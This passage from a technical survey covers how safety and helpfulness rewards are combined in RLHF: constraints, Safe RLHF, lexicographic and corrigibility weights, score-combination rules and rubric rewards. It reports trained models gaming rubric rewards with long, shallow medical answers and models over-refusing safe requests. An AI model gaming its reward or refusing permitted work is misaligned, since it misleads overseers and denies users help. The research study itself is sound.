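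A KL penalty for moving away from the original model can break the tie. Suppose the original model follows A half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The best policy then follows A 30% of the time if the weight on harm is 1.085, but 73% if it is 0.9 and 12% if it is 1.2. A suitable weight exists, but the designer has to find it, and it can change with the model and the prompts.

A fixed penalty can also enforce the limit if it applies only to the amount by which *average* harm exceeds 0.3. In the example, H − 2 × max(0, C − 0.3) is highest when the agent follows A exactly 30% of the time, and any weight above 1 would give the same result. This total is not a weighted sum, because the penalty depends on the average over all responses. If the penalty instead applied to each response's harm above 0.3, following A would lose 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points each time, so the agent would always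 follow B.

### Choices that no weight selects

Szepesvári notes that random choices can be hard to justify on websites or in self-driving cars, where people may demand an explanation. If an agent can't choose at random, weighted sums can miss good policies.

Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. The third policy is *undominated*, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on both goals and better on one. With weights w and 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest total. Yet it is the only policy that meets a constraint of at least 0.3 on both goals. If it scored 0.6 on both, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

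An agent that chooses between the first two policies by coin flip averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third policy on both goals. If the second goal must average at least 0.3, a random agent can average 0.7 on the first goal, but an agent limited to one policy gets at most 0.4. The dual bound is 0.7 in both cases, so the single-policy agent has a duality gap of 0.3. This is why the zero-gap theorem needs random policies. However, good averages may not satisfy a designer who cares about each run, because every run of the coin-flip agent scores zero on one goal.

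Finding a non-random policy that meets the limits can also be very hard. Szepesvári describes a proof by Eugene Feinberg in which an agent travels between N towns and earns a point each time it leaves the first one. The limits can require exactly the return earned by leaving that town once every N steps. A non-random policy meets them only if it visits every other town once before coming back, and deciding whether such a tour exists is famously difficult. If random choices are allowed, the constrained problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

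### Adjusting the weight during training

Developers usually let the training process find the multiplier. After each policy update, they change it according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The weight on harm rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack.

In the example with policies A and B, the multiplier rises by 0.7η whenever the agent follows A and falls by 0.3η whenever it follows B. Once the multiplier gets close to 1, the agent switches between the two. The rises and falls balance only if the agent follows A in 30% of the updates, so the average policy over training is the best one. But the last policy is either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which is useless. To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep many saved versions of the model and pick one at random for each run.

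Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the usual guarantees cover only these averages. They cite a result in which the violation of the limit after K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), so halving the violation takes 16 times as many updates.

The outcome also depends on whether the policy or the multiplier changes faster. Most methods change the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. In Szepesvári's simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the policy settled at the right mixture, though slowly. Paternain and colleagues conclude that methods with a fast policy and a slow multiplier converge to the optimal solution. In the example with A and B, the multiplier and the dual value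 can converge under such a method, but the policy cannot.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds a provisional, "optimistic" step to each update, which damps the swings so that the last policy converges too. The paper first proves convergence for a model that can represent any distribution over responses.

A weight that changes during training can still lead to a bad policy. In the brevity experiment in the previous section, the Lagrangian version collapsed into short guesses.

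### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They designed the cost model to give harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Annotators agreed more often when they judged the two qualities separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

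Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. They trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding prompts written to provoke harmful responses from the second round on. On the test prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In Elo ratings based on human comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual scale, this means people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

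These results include the effects of new data and repeated training, so a comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of adjusting the weight during training. Dai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness minus cost times a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

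That result doesn't contradict the duality theorem, under which the weighted problem has the same best value as the constrained problem for some fixed weight. The best weight may lie between two of those tested, such as 2 and 5. Training with a changing weight may also reach policies that training with a fixed weight doesn't.

The limit applies to the cost model's scores, which are themselves a proxy for harm. In the third round, the cost model classified 85.9% of test responses correctly as safe or harmful. A language model can therefore meet the limit while giving harmful responses that the cost model misses.

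### Limits on the rewards themselves

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop training from pushing a proxy reward too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a person's reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured quality by averaging several other automatic scores for wording and diversity, but did not ask people to rate the replies.

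Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. Because the rewards were correlated, the best stopping point for the two together differed from the best stopping point for each alone. The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding each reward at its joint stopping point. The multiplier on each reward can be negative, so a reward becomes a penalty when it overshoots that point.

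Across five runs, Moskovitz and colleagues found that this method ended with higher quality than an ordinary weighted sum, even though they had chosen the sum's weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Results were worse when the targets were 10% too high or too low. Maximizing the weighted sum with an upper limit on each reward also gave worse results, which they attribute to unstable training.

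The method still needs some measure of true quality to find the targets. One version searched for them during a single run of 256,000 steps, twice the usual length, which avoided many separate runs. The range of reasonable targets was small with only two rewards, so the search might be harder with more rewards.

### What a limit on the average allows

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls a limit on average harm the standard objective for constrained training from human feedback. But such a limit allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero, so they meet a limit of zero even though one is seriously harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead counts a response as safe only if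 its own cost is at most zero.

The best policy under an average limit on harm may concentrate harmful responses on the prompts where they add the most helpfulness per unit of harm, and give safe responses elsewhere. Once the average is below the limit, the limit provides no incentive to reduce harm further, whereas a fixed penalty always rewards a further reduction.

#### Limits that hold with high probability

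A model's average cost on a sample of prompts can be below the limit by luck. To address this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose HC-RLHF, a method that trains a model under a stricter limit and then tests it on prompts not used in training. The method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is within the original limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

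Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost in the test is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With 400 responses, the 95% upper bound is about 0.02, so the model fails. With 1,600 responses and the same average, the bound is about −0.04, so it passes.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability. But "safe" still means a low average score from the cost model, and a test of 1,600 responses would have an 85% chance of missing a disaster that happens once in 10,000 responses.

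#### Limits on the worst responses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Suppose the reference model's costs on four responses are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the new model's are 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average falls from 1.5 to 1.25, but the worst cost rises. The new model would fail a test of *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires its cost to be no higher than the reference model's at every rank.

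The condition they use in training, called RAD, is weaker. It averages the improvements over the ranks, counting any rank that gets worse as zero. In the example, the improvements are 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the average is 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if the worst cost rose to 500. The researchers acknowledge that the measure does not guarantee dominance. A designer can put more weight on the highest costs. With all the weight on the highest quarter, the measure would be zero here, and any positive requirement would rule out the new model. The researchers report that RAD made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on an outside test, and kept them about as helpful.

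Another option is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst responses. In the example, this average rises from 3 to 5 for the worst quarter, so a limit of 4 would exclude the new model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that maximizes the average reward of the worst responses.

A designer can also set a separate limit for each training example, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does for models that learn by imitation. Low harm on one example then can't offset high harm on another. The Lagrangian has a separate multiplier for each example instead of one weight for all of them. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so the method lets an example exceed its limit but applies a penalty.

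### Strict priorities

A designer may want safety to come first no matter how useful an unsafe action would be. Under a *lexicographic* ordering, the agent maximizes the first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what level of safety is achievable, as they would when setting a limit.

A large weight can have the same effect when small losses of safety are impossible. Suppose the safest actions score 1 for safety, all others score at most 0.9, and the task reward lies between 0 and 10. Choosing one of the other actions loses at least 0.1 for safety and gains at most 10 on the task, so any safety weight above 100 makes one of the safest actions best. If there were also actions with safety scores of 0.99, 0.999 and so on, no finite weight would always be enough.

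Even when a large weight ranks the right policy first, it doesn't rank all the others correctly. Suppose three actions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for safety and the task. One policy takes the first action half the time and the third otherwise, so it averages (0.5, 0). Another takes the first action 49.99% of the time and the second otherwise, so it averages (0.4999, 0.5001). Strict priority for safety ranks the first policy higher. With a safety weight of 1,000, the totals are 500 and about 500.4, so the sum ranks the second policy higher. A larger weight still allows such reversals, but only between policies with a smaller difference in safety.

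Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a reward based only on states and actions reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, some weighted sum of those rewards does too. Except in degenerate cases, no weighted sum reproduces the rankings given by strict priorities, limits or the minimum of several rewards, so no reward based only on states and actions does either. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* for a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems.

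Making one chosen policy optimal is much easier than matching a full ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, but a designer would need to know the policy to write that reward. They focus on the full ranking because training may not reach the optimum.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes methods for training agents directly on a strict ordering of rewards. One method estimates each action's future safety reward, discards actions that fall more than a tolerance τ below the best, and chooses among the rest by task reward. Without a tolerance, tiny errors in the estimates would break every tie, and the task reward would hardly matter. If τ is smaller than every difference between action values, the method converges to the exact solution under standard conditions.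 Otherwise, the agent can eventually lose up to τ/(1 − γ) in safety reward, which is 1 point for τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The method does not guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

#### Priorities built from weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a weighted sum to give safety priority over the task. An AI system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's total reward has five terms, in order of priority:

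1. waiting for a person's decision;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the total is still a weighted sum. Let the weights be α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order. If the task reward lies between −B and B, and any irreversible effect has a penalty of at least c, the other conditions are

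α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅  
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅  
α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

The last condition ensures that the loss from an irreversible effect always exceeds the gain from the task, since the loss is at least cα₄ and the gain is at most 2Bα₅. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. If c is 0.001 instead, α₄ must be more than 2,000 times α₅. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weights meet the conditions.

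Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that every best policy in a one-step game waits for the person, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. A second theorem allows for errors in planning and in the learned total reward. Weights that barely meet the conditions leave little room for such errors. With the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most about 11%. With weights of 70, 50, 41, 40 and 1 and the same error, it is at most about 0.6%. But larger weights also magnify errors in the learned safety terms, so the combined error may grow.

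## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores in language models

Nayebi's conditions require known limits on the task reward and the penalties. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores usually come from learned models, whose outputs have no natural zero or common unit. A developer who adds two such scores also sets how much helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm, often without knowing how much that is.

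### What comparisons can determine

Developers can fit a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model to separate sets of human comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and predicts that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A lead of 1 point means that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means about 95%.

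The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 4 points to every score changes none of the predictions, and the comparisons can't determine where zero is. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this as a general property of the method. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) add in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 0 may therefore belong to a good answer on one prompt and a terrible one on another.

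The unit measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that multiplying the rewards and the randomness in people's choices by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. A lead of 3 points can mean that one answer is much better, or only that people agree about a small difference. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, and just as many might prefer one without instructions for making poison, so the two leads would be equal. As with the mismatched proxies discussed earlier, the developer has to get the exchange rate between the two scores from somewhere else.

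### Rules that depend on the zero or the unit

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in two ways. The harmful answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0 for both. The harmful answer therefore has a higher total score (1) than the refusal (0).

Another rule applies the *log-sigmoid* function, ln(1/(1 + e^(−r))), to each score before adding. This function is close to r for very negative scores and levels off just below zero for high ones. The harmful answer gets −0.05 for helpfulness and −2.13 for harmlessness, a total of −2.18. The refusal gets −0.69 for each, a total of −1.39, so it ranks higher.

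Adding 4 points to both harmlessness scores changes none of the harmlessness model's predictions. The sums become 5 and 4, so the harmful answer still leads by 1. But the log-sigmoid totals become −0.18 and −0.71, so the harmful answer now wins under that rule too. It also wins if the developer takes the lower of the two scores. It had lost under both of these rules before the shift.

Changing the unit also affects the sum. If the harmlessness scores are doubled from the original example, the harmful answer's sum falls to −1 and the refusal wins. If they are halved, the harmful answer narrowly wins under the log-sigmoid, with a total of −1.36 against −1.39 for the refusal. The table shows whether changing one model's scores can change which answer to a prompt has the higher total.

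| Rule | Shifting the zero | Changing the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | Yes |
| Product of non-negative scores | Yes | No |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | Yes | Yes |
| Switch or gate at a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes |

Developers can define a score so that zero has a specific meaning. *Pragma-VL* (2026) uses a harmlessness scale from −2 to 2, on which a bare refusal of a sensitive request scores 0 and a refusal that explains the risks can score 2. The safety model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was trained on single answers labelled safe or unsafe, so its scores have a natural dividing line, while the helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a safety set or a helpfulness set and used only the matching score, rather than adding the two. This avoids having to set an exchange rate between the scores, but the safety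 model has no effect on answers to queries in the helpfulness set.

### How far one score can make up for another

When the two scores are added, a high enough helpfulness score can offset any harmlessness score, however low. For example, an answer with a harmlessness score of −100 and a helpfulness score of 101 still ranks above a refusal with a total score of 0.

With log-sigmoids, an answer's helpfulness term is always below 0, and the refusal in the example already gets −0.69. Extra helpfulness therefore adds less than 0.69, so no answer with a harmlessness score below −1.10 can score higher overall than the refusal. Under the minimum, this cutoff is 0. Gates, such as the trust-anchored gating described earlier, withhold one reward completely until the answer has earned the other.

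Stricter rules for combining the scores can cause more refusals. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a good answer to an innocent question about knives scores 3 for helpfulness and −0.1 for harmlessness. The refusal ranks higher under the minimum, 0 against −0.1. The answer ranks higher under the log-sigmoid rule, −0.79 against −1.39, and under the sum, 2.9 against 0.

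Stricter rules can also weaken the learning signal. When the reward is the minimum of the two scores, an answer whose harmlessness score is the lower one gains nothing by becoming more helpful. The log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.88 at a score of −2 but only 0.05 at 3, so improving an answer that already scores well adds little reward. This can help, since very high scores from a learned model are often unreliable.

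### Mixing the data instead of the scores

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a single preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Their first dataset had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke the assistant and marked the more harmful of two answers.

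A model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness was right much less than half the time on the other, presumably because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one. Models trained on both did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to how the two were weighted. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

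Helpfulness and harmlessness were hard to balance in reinforcement learning. Early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on any dangerous prompt. Workers had also marked the worst answers, so the data contained little about how to answer dangerous requests well. Using more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers found this balance by experiment and did not prove anything about the combined score.

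Newer reward models have the same difficulty. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that models trained on both goals don't consistently match models trained on only one. The model trained only on harmlessness even beat the one trained only on helpfulness on several adversarial tests of helpfulness, including factual accuracy and following precise instructions.

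### Llama 2's switch

*Llama 2* (2023) describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with scores between 0 and 1. Each answer's reward comes from only one of them. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the safety threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. An unsafe answer that scores above the threshold gets its full helpfulness score if its prompt is untagged.

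On an untagged prompt, the switch guarantees only that a flagged answer loses to any unflagged answer whose helpfulness score is at least 0.15, because the flagged answer earns less than 0.15. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 still loses to a flagged answer with a safety score of 0.14. Meta then transformed and rescaled the rewards, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. Those steps preserve the order of the answers, so they can't correct such a reversal.

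### Rules with fitted weights

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, still added the scores but fitted the weights to a particular helpfulness model. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of an answer, for example that it contains an apology, judges the user or complies with the request. The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and some combinations of them.

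Written rules determine how answers should rank. If the model should refuse a request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance. The researchers fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic answers each, penalising every pair in which the better answer didn't lead by at least 1 point. In the earlier example, the harmful answer leads by 3 points on helpfulness, so the rules would have to favour the refusal by at least 4 points to avoid the penalty.

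This uses examples of the desired ranking to set how much the rules count relative to the helpfulness score, but it doesn't guarantee that ranking for new answers. The probabilities never exceed 1, so with fixed weights the rules can change the total by only a limited amount, and a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh them. Mu and colleagues checked the ranking on held-out answers, then had researchers on their team evaluate the trained models without knowing which was which.

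| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, although only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. An earlier version of the model trained on human safety data had refused every safe request in the researchers' test. Its training data contained too few examples of people ranking needless refusals low.

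### A sum that works like "and"

Wang and colleagues proved a result about the total score. They call an answer "good" on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Subtracting the reference's score from the answer's score removes the arbitrary zero point, and the sigmoid of the difference is the probability that the answer is good on that property.

If people judge the properties of a given answer independently, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the probabilities for each property. The logarithm of that product is the total of the log-sigmoids. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^total, which here is the probability that the answer is good on every property. Sampling from this policy is therefore equivalent to sampling from the original model and keeping only the answers judged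 good on every property.

In the example, if the refusal is the reference for both properties, the harmful answer is good on both with probability 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11. The refusal ties with itself on each property, so it is good on both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the judgements are independent. Without independence, two properties that each hold half the time could both hold anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, and the separate scores don't determine how often they do.

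Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid sum against the best of nine weighted sums, using a small PaLM 2 model and the comparisons from Bai and colleagues. At every strength of the KL penalty, the log-sigmoid sum more often produced answers that beat the original model's typical answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained on the raw sum tended to do well on one and badly on the other. The judge was a larger preference model trained on the same kind of data, so it may share some of the reward models' errors.

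The two steps were also tested separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as expected, because a shift in this reward cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid without a suitable reference made results worse.

### Products and caps

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Two separate models give the scores, each from 0 to 1.

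When the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, a severe violation earns 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal would also earn almost nothing, so the helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.4 and 1. The answer earns 0.09 and the refusal earns 0.4. Higher helpfulness can still make up for lower safety in some cases, since a borderline answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 earns 0.45, more than the refusal.

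Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. In automatic grading, the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The new training also used different example answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, and the paper has no theorem about that effect.

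*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts with safety as the only reward. The share of its answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but its refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%.

A second version capped the helpfulness score at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals, and left other scores unchanged. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and the larger Qwen model classified 86.5% of answers as safe. A different safety classifier rated 98.1% as safe, so the estimate of the remaining risk depends heavily on the judge. The caps guarantee the intended order only when acceptable answers score above −5, which depends on the helpfulness model's zero point and unit.

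### Rewards that depend on the prompt

Developers can reduce needless refusals by using a different reward for harmless prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, the grading instructions for harmless prompts give any refusal the lowest grade, 1 out of 5.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward helpfulness on harmless prompts and a safe final answer on harmful ones. On harmful prompts, the model also earns up to 0.3 for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning before it answers. They expected this to help the model distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones.

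When they added the two rewards for harmful prompts and gave every token the total, the reasoning became more and more harmful. This also made answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, as DCPO does for answers and confidence, made training stable. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and refusals best among the open models of its size that they tested. All the evidence is experimental.

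### Rubrics with many criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually written for a particular prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum of the criterion scores as the basic reward formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes an alternative in which a judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

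When scores are summed, a model can miss the most important criterion and make up the points on easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in medical advice. Training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another language model graded both. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

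The incentive to mention relevant items without analysing them was visible before training. Across 300 medical cases, such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the lost quality.

The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a model meets three independent criteria with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising one of the 0.9 probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.018 to the group's expected score, while raising the 0.2 probability by 0.1 adds 0.081. In an equally weighted average, either change would add about 0.033. But if all three probabilities are 0.2, raising any of them by 0.1 adds only 0.004, so the model has little to learn from.

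Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when there are faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 on those criteria and 35.0 on the rubric score. It was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by scoring well on another. The paper describes its analysis as an argument about the objective, not a proof that training converges.

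Other papers use different gates. *CARE* (2026) reduces the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against reward hacking. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer method for criteria that depend on one another, reducing the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite probably fails. For example, advice about a dose deserves little credit if the diagnosis is wrong. This method did better than a plain sum and a strict gate on three benchmarks, with relative gains over the sum of up to 15.5%.

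Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, as some exam-scoring methods do. Their method scored 1.7 points higher on average than standard GRPO. It assumes that meeting any criterion suggests higher overall quality, which is less plausible when one criterion rewards detail and another rewards withholding it.

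#### Equal weights and unequal influence

Rubric scores also have the problem of zeros and units. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give continuous scores. It defines a criterion's *gain* as the difference between its average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 30. An answer that meets only the first two gets 20 points from them, so it loses to an answer that meets only the third and gets 30. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels each criterion's baseline score but not its gain.

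Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the true labels to calculate the gains. The share fell partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise.

Fan and colleagues prove that the difference between two answers' totals is exactly the sum of three parts: the difference in the number of criteria met times the average gain, the effect of unequal gains, and noise. The identity shows what causes a wrong ranking but doesn't rule one out. Their method limits how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two answers. In their experiments it ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared, but they did not prove this result.
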